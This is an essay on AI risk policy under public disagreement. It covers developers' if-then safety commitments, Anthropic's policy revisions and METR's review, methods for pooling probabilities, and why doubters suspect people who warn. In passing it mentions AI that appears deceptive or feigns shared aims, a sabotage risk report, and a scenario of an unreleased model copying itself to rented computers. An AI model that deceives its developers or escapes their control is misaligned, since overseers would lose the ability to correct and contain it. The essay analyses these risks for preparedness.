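Karnofsky's main example is a model that can guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The trigger, or "tripwire", might be that the model gives a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon that causes catastrophic damage. This person would have a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. Once a model can do this, the developer may release it only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get such help from the released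 version, and must protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that terrorists are very unlikely to steal them.

The ideal test would compare how well novices with and without the model could make the weapon in a laboratory, but nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can give people harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but this is slow and expensive, so developers mostly use quick question-and-answer tests, which are much easier than making a weapon. A model that fails them is probably not dangerous, but a model that passes may or may not be. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer by making the protections compulsory when a model seems close to the tripwire.

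He thought such commitments could appeal to people who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive. People who expect it soon would get real protections soon, and people who doubt it would expect to pay for little more than tests. The worked example partly supports this. If q is 30%, a plan to watch for evidence and then restrict has an expected loss of 0.65 for the doubters, against 1.2 if the government waits and never learns anything. For the worried, the expected losses are 109 and 200. Both groups should support the plan over waiting if monitoring costs less than about 0.5, but the worried would still rather prepare now, which has an expected loss of 90.

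Karnofsky acknowledges that the proposal has limits. Developers can probably never rule out that a model has a dangerous capability, and harms that build up through many small incidents have no clear tripwire. A company that keeps its commitments may also lose ground to one that made none. His answer was an escape clause that would let a developer stop complying if a competitor without such commitments was close to building more capable models. He expected regulation to be necessary in the long run.

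### What happened when models approached the triggers

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and by early 2026 eleven other companies had adopted similar ones. Some of these policies have led to action. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic tightened its security and introduced filters that block dangerous requests and answers.

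These companies acted before they knew that anyone had crossed a tripwire, much as Karnofsky's buffer requires. But in announcing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) says the thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the tests can't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

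Another threshold, for AI that can do AI research, shows how a trigger can change as a model approaches it. Under the older policy, a model would reach the first level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to make a case that it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level. But Anthropic (2026) said in its record of policy changes that ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

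Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced this threshold and the next with a single, higher one. A model now met the threshold only if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The new version also removed language implying that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. Williams and Freund explain the company's reasons in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy). Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. It also said that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly measures or even a pause.

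That incentive is a problem for any trigger when the organization bound by it also judges whether it has been met. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new version, and still worry that it makes the release of dangerous models more likely. On balance, they prefer openness about the constraints to a promise that the company would not keep. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised regular reports on risk, although it still largely judges its own progress.

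Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast". One reader replied on LessWrong that nobody has committed to pausing under some condition if they can change the commitment at any time. The reader is right that outsiders could not safely rely on a pause. The 2025 safeguards suggest that a revisable policy may still make a company prepare earlier than it otherwise would, but that is weaker protection.

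Anthropic clarified in April that the new early-warning threshold meant a doubling in the progress of AI capabilities as a whole, not in the productivity of researchers. By July the policy had reached version 3.4 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026). In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July had been low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

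METR had unusual access to Anthropic's data, but outsiders still can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. AP (2026) reported the finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is not quite what the threshold measures, since a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying more computers.

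Five days after METR's review, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. According to its stock-market filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. The day before the declaration, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

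Declaring early that a threshold has been reached is sensible if the response takes time to prepare. However, the required response had become modest and did not include a pause. According to Williams and Freund, under version 3.0 Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals on its published safety roadmap when it reaches this threshold. Anthropic also recommends that developers across the industry provide a strong argument that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely, but it doesn't promise to do so alone.

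Some people think the important triggers were met long ago. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks what conditions people would have written in 2020, such as AI that appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' aims. It argues that AI models have met all or nearly all of them, and that companies should therefore pause. This exercise is a useful check on whether people keep moving the triggers. But someone who writes the conditions afterwards can choose ones that have already been met, and people sometimes change a threshold because they have learned that the old one measured the wrong thing.

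### Errors and delays

In the worked example, a threat that the tests miss has the same effect as a disaster that strikes early. If q is 5%, the worried should prefer waiting to preparing only if the tests would miss a real threat less than about 11% of the time. False alarms matter too, because they would lead the government to pay 300 to restrict something harmless. If q is still 5% and the tests never miss a real threat, waiting loses its advantage for the worried once the chance of a false alarm is above about 6%. Few tests for a new kind of danger are likely to be that accurate.

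Officials also have to respond in time. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies have written triggers for themselves without working out how companies and governments would respond together. Without steady funding, monitoring turns into occasional check-ins that give no early warning. Mengesha also cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid a shared catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay, even among those who understood the stakes.

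Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their if-then plans for a common set of scenarios. They would state what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Some might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. A bond would give a company a reason to keep its promise but also make it more reluctant to admit that a trigger had been met, so someone else would have to judge whether it had.

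Governments may eventually take over some of these judgements. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposed US bills that would let the government block dangerous AI models. Most measures in the strongest bill, the SAFE AI Act, would take 18 months to start.

While they wait for evidence, governments can prepare responses without agreeing on which disaster is most likely. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point to Britain, where an influenza pandemic topped the official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. They also criticise the UK's National Security Risk Assessment for leaving out emerging risks more than two years away, or with an estimated chance below 1 in 100,000 per year.

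Mengesha and colleagues instead start from a varied set of AI crises and ask what a government would need to be able to do in each. If an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers, for example, somebody would have to notice, and some agency would have to take charge and have the legal power to shut the computers down. The researchers rated each capability by whether it would help, whether the government could use it in time, whether anything else could replace it, and what harm it might do.

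In a small pilot study, the ability to mobilise government institutions and the ability to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules tested. If a larger study confirmed this, sceptics and people worried about the risk might agree on some preparations without first agreeing on a decision rule. The evidence is thin so far, because the research team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did most of the judging itself. The team also found that governments could rarely use a capability in time unless they had prepared it beforehand, so a government that plans to wait for a trigger still has to spend some money in advance.

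## Choosing for a public that disagrees about the risk

Preparing costs money before anyone knows whether the threat is real, and the doubters will think most of that money wasted. The government acts for both the doubters and the worried, so it needs a decision rule that takes both views into account. One option is to combine the two groups' probabilities into one and then minimise expected loss as before.

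### Two ways to average

The plain average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%. At that probability, the expected loss is about 101 for Wait and 50 for Prepare, so the government should clearly prepare.

Many forecasters instead take the geometric mean of the odds. The doubters' odds that the threat is real are 1 to 832, and the worried group's are 1 to 4. The square root of 832 × 4 is about 58, so the merged odds are 1 to 58, a probability of 1.70%. This is just above the 1.67% threshold, so Prepare is slightly better, with an expected loss of 16.8 compared with 17.0 for Wait. If the doubters had said 0.11% instead of 0.12%, the merged probability would be below the threshold and this method would favor Wait.

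The method also determines how large each group has to be for its preferred policy to be chosen. If the government weights the groups by their share of the public, the plain average favours Prepare when the worried make up at least 8% of the public, but the geometric mean does so only when they make up nearly half.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, point out that the choice of pooling method would not matter if the threshold for acting were 50%, because both methods give a result above 50% exactly when the two probabilities add up to more than 100%. But cheap precautions against catastrophes have low thresholds, where the two methods can disagree.

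The correct method depends on where the numbers come from. Tammet and colleagues imagine a question about "Cambridge" that could refer to the English city or the one in Massachusetts. If the probability of a yes is 30% for one city and 80% for the other, and the two readings are equally likely, the overall probability is the plain average, 55%. An official who thinks one of the two groups understands the threat, but has no idea which, is in much the same position.

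The geometric mean of the sources' odds can be correct when the sources are overconfident. Suppose two sources both start at 50% and see independent evidence, and each reports odds of 16 to 1 when its evidence justifies only 4 to 1. Multiplying the justified odds gives 16 to 1, which is also the geometric mean of the two reports. This example doesn't fit the doubters and the worried, who start from different priors and may have seen the same evidence.

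According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), though, the geometric mean typically does better than the plain average on real forecasts, perhaps because it gives more weight to experts who think something very unlikely. The LessWrong post *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that one unreliable source can move the geometric mean without limit. If the doubters said one in a million, the geometric mean would fall to 0.05%, while the plain average would stay at 10%. A reader of the post gave an example in which one high estimate distorts the plain average instead. Nine people say that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The plain average is 1 in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain.

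The case for the plain average is stronger here. It ranks the policies exactly as averaging the two groups' expected losses would, and the geometric mean's track record comes from questions that people could later settle. But an official who has good reason to think that one group is mistaken, like the tenth person in the lottery example, should not give that group half the weight.

### When everyone agrees for opposite reasons

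In the worked example, the two groups agree on how bad each outcome would be. If both prefer one policy to another, anyone whose probability lies between theirs will share that preference, so averaging their probabilities never overrides a unanimous view. It can do so when people also disagree about how good or bad the outcomes are.

In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) studied rules that combine a group's beliefs and, separately, its values. They wanted a rule that would preserve any belief everyone shared and satisfy the Pareto principle, under which a group should not choose one option when everyone prefers another. They proved that the only rules that always meet both requirements copy one person's beliefs and ignore everyone else's. Philippe Mongin later proved a similar result for people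 who follow Savage's axioms.

Averaging people's beliefs and values can lead society to reject an option that everyone prefers. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so he expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from the duel and prefers to fight. If society averages their beliefs and values, it gives each man a 50% chance of winning and values the duel at −2 whoever wins, the average of 1 for the winner and −5 for the loser. Society should therefore prefer no duel, even though both men want one.

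Most people would side with the average, since the men agree only because at least one of them is badly wrong about his chances. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls it spurious unanimity when people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. In one of his examples, a poor country is considering a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to end the country's old way of life. The rest want it because they expect it to add a little convenience and leave that way of life unchanged. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an outside funder no reason to build the bridge, since the funder cannot accept both sets of reasons.

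Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore weaken the Pareto principle. They require society to follow a unanimous preference between options only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. This removes the impossibility, and they prove that society's beliefs must then be a weighted average of individual beliefs, and its values a weighted sum of individual values. The theorem gives the plain average some theoretical support, but it doesn't determine the weights.

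Averaging can still go badly wrong when people know different things. Mongin describes an urn with few white balls, say one in ten. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, and an observer asks each how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Both have drawn white, so each thinks the other probably drew black and answers 10%. The average is 10%, but an observer who works out why they said 10% will realise that both drew white, so the total is certainly even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a related objection to the weakened Pareto principle, since people may agree on a probability only because each has different private information. The remedy is for people to share their evidence before anyone averages their conclusions, but sharing evidence did little to close the gap in the 2023 study of AI risk.

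A government could also keep a set of probabilities instead of merging them into one. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) allows this as long as every probability in the set is a weighted average of what individuals believe. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) explains that this result follows from respecting unanimity only where people have the same tastes about the outcomes. The range from 0.12% to 20% would qualify, but an official could not extend it to 90% unless a member of the public believed the probability was that high.

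### Ruling out bets

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) offers another test for unanimous agreements. Everyone affected must prefer the new arrangement, and there must be a single belief under which they would all prefer it. The duel fails because no single belief can give both men a better than 83% chance of winning. A bet on the price of oil also fails because, under any shared belief, one side can expect to gain only if the other expects to lose.

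An investment can pass even when the parties disagree about its chance of success. In one example, a computer scientist thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success but can't afford to risk $1 million of her own. An investor thinks the chance is only 30% but can easily bear the risk, and puts up the money in return for half the profit. Both would still want the deal if they agreed on either estimate, because it moves the risk to someone who can bear it.

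An official can apply this test without knowing what anyone believes, which matters when people have reasons to misreport their beliefs. However, it applies only to changes that everyone already wants. The doubters prefer Wait and the worried prefer Prepare, so the test cannot settle that choice. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler themselves think averaging is more suitable when a country has to decide as a whole, for example whether to build nuclear power plants or go to war.

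### Beliefs that reasonable people can reject

All these methods assume that the probabilities deserve some weight. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny this for one kind of threat in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic, and argue that none of them works for human extinction from AI:

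- *Past cases.* Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. Nothing similar enough to extinction from AI has ever happened.
- *Theory.* Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones occur. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and of how governments will respond to it.
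- *Judgement.* Forecasters can ask people to trust them because they have been right before. But success in predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best argument is that it would take an enormous track record to show that a forecaster overstates small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event, and another is just as good but never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that reliably showing the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. In the worked example, a forecaster who never went below 2% would change every recommendation to wait into a recommendation to prepare. By the same formula, detecting that habit would still take millions of forecasts.

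They also suspect that the errors mostly overstate the risk. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and some scoring rules penalize forecasters far more for calling a real danger impossible than for overestimating one that doesn't exist.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". In their view, those who propose restrictions carry the burden of proof. A government that wants to stop companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, has to give the people who would lose out a justification they could accept. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible, and they don't object to forecasting AI's progress or its economic effects.

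### Uncertainty cuts both ways

One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's AI as Normal Technology replied that if forecasts are unreliable, the essay's own confidence isn't justified. Its claim that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk is also a forecast about something that has never happened. The reader added that policies should help whether the risk is high or negligible. Another reader noted that any choice of priorities implies a view of how likely the dangers are.

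The principle about reasonable rejection has a similar difficulty. Choosing Wait means acting on a low estimate of the risk, which worried people can reasonably reject. If the state may not act on any belief that reasonable people can reject, it may neither prepare nor wait. The principle gives an answer only if coercing people needs more justification than failing to protect them. Many liberals think it does, and this is a good reason to demand more evidence for Restrict than for Prepare. But people can also lose their freedom, along with everything else, when the state fails to protect them, so there must be a limit to how much more justification coercion needs.

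Defenders of forecasting add that stated numbers make people accountable. Without them, a critic who calls a risk "negligible" and an activist who calls it "serious" may not know how far apart they are. An example in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay supports this better than it supports their own claim that numbers communicate badly. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times too high for them to call it optimism, a disagreement people could see only because Khan gave a number.

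Forecasters are harder to hold accountable for predictions of extinction, since nobody would be alive afterward to score them. People can check forecasts of nearer events, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these are useful. But the results of the 2022 tournament suggest that officials cannot use a good record on nearer events to decide whose extinction forecast to trust.

Even good forecasts can also mislead officials if they already account for the government's response. Another reader of the newsletter noted that the chance of a deadly asteroid impact would look tiny if it included our attempts to deflect the asteroid, yet this would be no reason to stop trying. Published forecasts of AI catastrophe can have the same defect. Suppose a forecaster in the worked example thinks the threat is 2% likely to be real and expects the government to prepare. Preparation cuts the danger to 40% of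 what it would have been, so the forecaster should give a 0.8% chance of catastrophe. An official who mistook this figure for p would decide to wait, which would make the forecast wrong. Governments should ask forecasters for the probability of catastrophe under each policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a survey number alone is a poor reason to restrict anyone's freedom. Their argument is much weaker against the Prepare policy, which places a small burden on everyone and is the best option over a wide range of probabilities.

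### Policies that both camps accept

In their later *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right and recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. A summary by the Austin ML Journal Club (2025) lists resilience measures, including protecting democratic institutions, building the technical and policy skills that any defence would need, and taking steps that help however AI develops. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* contrasts this approach with the "false comfort of prediction".

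They still held this view in 2026. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) warns that governments that don't invest in resilience may be forced into more burdensome and less effective measures, such as trying to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands. Such a policy relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. In the worked example's terms, they oppose Restrict and support many measures that resemble Prepare.

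Whether they would support Prepare itself depends on how strictly they apply their test. If "negligible" means a probability of zero, Prepare fails because it costs 10 and prevents nothing. It would pass if it brought other benefits worth more than 10, as a stock of medical supplies might in an ordinary flu season. Without such benefits, the strict test lets the doubters veto even a precaution that costs 10 and that the worried expect to save 120.

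People with very different forecasts have still agreed on some policies. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates rapidly once AI systems automate AI research. The *AI 2027* team expects AI to transform the world within a decade, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect gradual change like that from earlier technologies. Both groups agreed that AI should not control critical systems on its own, that nobody should let AI systems improve themselves without monitoring, that developers should be open about their work and submit to independent audits, and that governments should build the capacity to track AI progress.

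Mongin might ask whether the two camps' agreement on audits is spurious, since one may want audits to catch an AI takeover and the other to catch ordinary product failures. But the agreement does not depend on their conflicting beliefs, because someone who switched camps would still have a reason to want audits. Two duellists, by contrast, agree to fight only because each expects to win, and either would withdraw if he adopted the other's beliefs.

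### Who pays for a compromise

People who agree on a list of policies may still disagree about how much to spend on them. In the worked example, by each group's own estimate, the doubters lose about 9 if Prepare is chosen over Wait, and the worried lose 110 if Wait is chosen over Prepare. It seems fair to choose the policy with the smaller loss. This rule always gives the same answer as an equally weighted average, so anyone who rejects the average should be suspicious of this argument too.

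The government can also change who bears the losses. Suppose each group is half of the public and normally bears half of every loss. The table gives each group's estimate of its own expected loss.

| Arrangement | The doubters' loss | The worried group's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.6 | 100 |
| Prepare, with the cost shared equally | 5.2 | 45 |
| Prepare, with the worried paying the whole cost | 0.2 | 50 |
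| Wait, with the doubters promising to cover the worried group's losses | 1.2 | 0 |

If the worried pay for Prepare, both groups expect to do better than under Wait. The doubters get some protection free, and the worried expect the protection to be worth more than they pay for it. The arrangement also passes the no-betting test, since both groups would want it at any shared probability above 3.3%. The worried could fairly complain that defence against a common danger is everyone's responsibility, but they would still be better off than if the government did nothing.

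The doubters' promise of compensation looks even more attractive, because both groups prefer it to sharing the cost of Prepare. It also passes the no-betting test, because both groups would accept it if everyone believed 0.12%. But it leaves the public unprotected. The doubters offer the money because they think they will almost certainly never have to pay, and the worried accept because they count on being paid. After a catastrophe, the doubters may be unable to pay or the worried may not be alive to collect. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler mention a stricter test, under which everyone must prefer the arrangement at every belief that anyone actually holds. The promise fails this test, because at 20% the doubters would expect to lose 200. But the test also rules out having the worried pay for Prepare, because at 0.12% they would be wasting their money.

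A better reason to distinguish the two arrangements is that people who are worried about the risk pay in advance and can afford to. Governments that rely on making companies liable for disasters face the same problem as the worried, because whoever owes compensation after a disaster may be unable to pay it. Liability is a useful substitute for precaution only up to the amount that a company or its insurer could pay.

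### Exaggeration

Comparing the sacrifices is fair only if both groups report their beliefs honestly. Suppose the second group thinks the threat is 2% likely to be real. It slightly prefers Prepare, which it expects to cost 18, to Wait, which it expects to cost 20. The plain average of the doubters' 0.12% and the second group's 2% is 1.06%, so the government should wait. This is reasonable because preparing would save the second group 2 and cost the doubters 9. But if the second group claims to believe 20%, the average rises to 10% and the government prepares, which costs the doubters 9 by their own estimate. Nobody can prove that the second group's claim was false.

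The doubters can't counter exaggeration by understating the risk, because even if they claim 0%, the average is still 10%. The geometric mean makes understatement too effective. By claiming 0.01% instead of 0.12%, they could cut the merged probability from 1.7% to 0.5% and get the policy they want. Tammet and colleagues show how to correct a source that overstates its log-odds by a known factor, but nobody can measure that factor for a threat with no record.

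Using the median belief would remove most of the temptation to exaggerate. Someone already above the median can't raise it by claiming a higher number, and the same is true in reverse for someone below it. But the median ignores how much the minority has at stake. If the doubters were 51% of the public, the government would wait, which would bring each doubter a small gain and each worried person a much larger expected loss.

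Asking the worried to pay is a more direct check on exaggeration. With the losses divided as in the table, people who really believe 20% should be willing to pay the whole 10, while people who believe 2% should refuse, because they would be paying 10 to save 6. The check is imperfect, since rich people can pay even if they are barely worried, and poor people may be unable to pay even if they are sincerely worried. It also works badly for Restrict, where most of the cost falls on the people whose activity the government halts. Compensating them in full would cost the worried 300, but they expect the policy to save the whole public only 190.

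Even honest compromises can become unfair if there are enough of them. If the worried group brought forward twenty threats like this one, the doubters would lose about 186 by their own estimate, more than half the cost of Restrict, for dangers they don't believe in. They would have better reason to accept this if they could expect help with other threats that worry them. A government can make that easier by setting one budget for precautions and letting all sides argue over how to divide it.

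## How doubters judge planners before the outcome is known

A doubter who has to help pay for Prepare will want to know why other people support it. There are three judgements the doubter might make about someone who does:

- *The planner is mistaken.* The planner thinks there is a 20% chance that the threat is real, and Prepare is the best policy for anyone who believes that. The doubter just thinks the figure is far too high.
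- *The planner is unreasonable.* Either no careful person could look at the evidence and arrive at 20%, or the plan doesn't follow from the belief. Someone who believes 20% and demands Restrict makes the latter error, because Prepare is the better policy at that probability.
- *The planner has a hidden motive.* The planner wants something else, such as the contract to supply the stockpile, and would call for preparation whatever the evidence.

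If a doubter thinks a planner is mistaken, the two can usefully exchange evidence. But a planner with a hidden motive would give the same warning whether or not the threat was real, so the doubter learns nothing from it. The threat may still be real, just as a river may flood even though a company that sells flood barriers profits from saying it will.

### Why a low prior breeds suspicion

Suppose 1,000 people speak publicly about a threat. A hundred of them have a hidden motive, and half of those would profess alarm. The other 900 say what they believe. When an observer hears one of the 1,000 sound the alarm, the chance that the speaker is sincere depends on how many of the 900 the observer would expect to be alarmed.

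| Share of sincere people the observer expects to be alarmed | Sincere and alarmed | Hidden motive and professing alarm | Probability of a hidden motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 50 | 74% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| 60% | 540 | 50 | 8% |

All three observers use Bayes' rule correctly and start with a 10% estimate that the speaker has a hidden motive. Hearing the speaker's alarm raises that estimate to 74% for the observer who thinks sincere people are very rarely alarmed. It slightly lowers the estimate for the observer who expects 60% of sincere people to be alarmed, because that observer thinks sincere people are more likely to be alarmed than self-interested people are to pretend to be.

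A doubter can accuse planners of bad faith without being cynical. Someone who gives the threat a probability of 0.12%, and thinks the evidence makes this obvious, will expect very few honest and well-informed people to be worried. When people say they are worried, a hidden motive will then seem to the doubter like the best explanation.

The weak point in this reasoning is the word "obvious". A doubter can think a threat is almost certainly unreal and still know that half of the people who have studied it disagree. For that doubter, an alarm is no evidence of a hidden motive. Researchers can survey people to estimate how many are sincerely worried, even if nobody can measure the probability of the threat.

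### Costly signals

A planner can't remove the suspicion just by claiming to be sincere, since anyone can say that. It helps more to do something self-interested people would rarely do, such as giving up a well-paid job to speak out. If only 5% of people with a hidden motive would make this sacrifice, and sincere people who are alarmed make it as readily as they spoke before, the observer who expects 2% now compares 5 people with a hidden motive to 18 sincere ones. The probability of a hidden motive falls from 74% to 22%.

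Economists call such an act a costly signal. In 1973 Michael Spence used the idea to explain why employers might value a degree even if students learn nothing useful. Employers can still infer something about ability from the degree if less able people find it harder to get.

The sacrifice has to put off a larger share of the people who are pretending than of those who are not. If it put off nine out of ten people in both groups, the observer would compare 5 with 1.8 and still arrive at 74%.

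Even a good signal may leave a lot of suspicion. The 22% is more than twice the observer's initial 10%, and it would fall back to 10% only if at most 2% of self-interested people would make the sacrifice. Sacrifice is also much better evidence that someone is sincere than that they are right, because people have given up careers for false beliefs. A doubter who stops suspecting a hidden motive may instead decide that the planner is mistaken or unreasonable.

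### Naive realism

The psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward used the term "naive realism" for people's conviction that they see the world as it is, so other reasonable people with the same information should agree with them. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) explain in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* that naive realists attribute disagreement to other people's character or biases. A doubter who thinks this way will underestimate how many sincere people are alarmed, which is the most important number in the table.

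People also tend to exaggerate how far apart the two sides are. Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995), in *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*, gave Stanford students an account of a racial attack in New York in which a young Black man died while fleeing a group of white pursuers. The 23 liberals, 20 conservatives and 16 political neutrals rated statements about the case, then predicted how liberals and conservatives would rate them. The real gap between liberals and conservatives was 9 points on a 100-point scale, but all three groups predicted a gap of 36 to 41 points. Every conservative was less hostile to the victim than even conservatives predicted the average conservative would be.

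Participants also thought ideology had influenced their own judgements less than other people's, including those of people on their own side. The samples were small and came from one university, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But the neutrals made the same mistake as the partisans, which suggests people can misjudge a dispute without taking sides in it.

In another study that Pronin and colleagues describe, Stanford students gave their opinions on ten issues, then read an anonymous fellow student's answers and rated how much good reasons and biases had shaped them. The more they disagreed with the answers, the less they attributed them to good reasons (a correlation of −0.58), but the correlation between disagreement and perceived bias was weak (0.18). This suggests that disagreement alone leads people to think the other side has poor reasons, but that they suspect a motive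 only when there is something more, such as money at stake.

However, people often overestimate the influence of money. In experiments by Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner, participants overestimated how much a payment would affect other people's willingness to give blood. In the table, an observer who makes this mistake would put the number of self-interested people who profess alarm too high and the number of sincere ones too low.

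The same fact about a person can also look like expertise or bias. Pronin and colleagues report that members of several groups, including varsity athletes and ethnic minority students, thought their own membership gave them more insight and less bias than members of the opposing group got from theirs. An engineer at an AI company may similarly think the job gives an unusually clear view of the danger, while an outsider sees a conflict of interest.

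### Which experts people believe

Asking an expert may not settle the matter between doubters and planners, because they may disagree about who is one. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, tested this on about 1,500 American adults. Participants read about an invented scientist with excellent credentials. Some saw him argue that climate change is real and dangerous, and others saw him argue that the evidence is too uncertain to say. All participants then said whether they thought he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

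In a study by Kahan and colleagues, 88% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted a scientist as an expert when he warned of danger, compared with 23% of those who valued hierarchy and individualism. The researchers call the underlying tendency cultural cognition, meaning that people form beliefs about risk that fit their values.

Some of this could be ordinary Bayesian reasoning. People with different values may have started with different priors, and someone confident in an answer has some reason to distrust an expert who gives the opposite one. But judging experts this way makes credentials much less useful for settling a dispute, because each side can accept the experts who agree with it and keep believing the science is on its side.

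In *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* (2017), the psychologist Sander van der Linden disputes a further prediction, arguing that telling people about a scientific consensus has largely failed to drive them further apart. He was defending his own research against Kahan's criticism, so he isn't a neutral judge. If he is right, though, people who dismiss one scientist may still respond to learning that most scientists agree. This is less help with a threat that experts disagree about.

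### Charges against people who warn about AI

In September 2026 several people at AI companies issued alarming public warnings, and on the 12th Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. Critics made all three judgements that month.

The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks the insiders are mistaken. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), he accepts that they are sincere, but writes that "just because they believe it doesn't mean we should believe them". He says nearly everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalist community, a movement that grew up around online writing about how to reason better. If so, a hundred members sharing a worry may be much weaker evidence than a hundred people reaching it independently.

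Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, considered anxiety about AI rational but called the recent public conversation "absurd and irresponsible". Others suspected an ulterior motive behind the warnings. Stauffer (2026), in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, noted that they coincided with a push for new regulations. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, saw a more immediate danger in letting the people who build AI decide how society governs it.

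Scott Alexander replied to the charge about motives the following month in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He distinguishes three versions of the charge, in which companies want to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to get rules that would shut out smaller competitors. He considers all three clearly false.

His best evidence is a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no affiliation with the companies. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Giving a number in a survey is milder than warning the public, and academics can benefit from attention too. But if roughly half of sincere experts are worried, an observer in the earlier table should be no more suspicious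 after hearing a warning than before.

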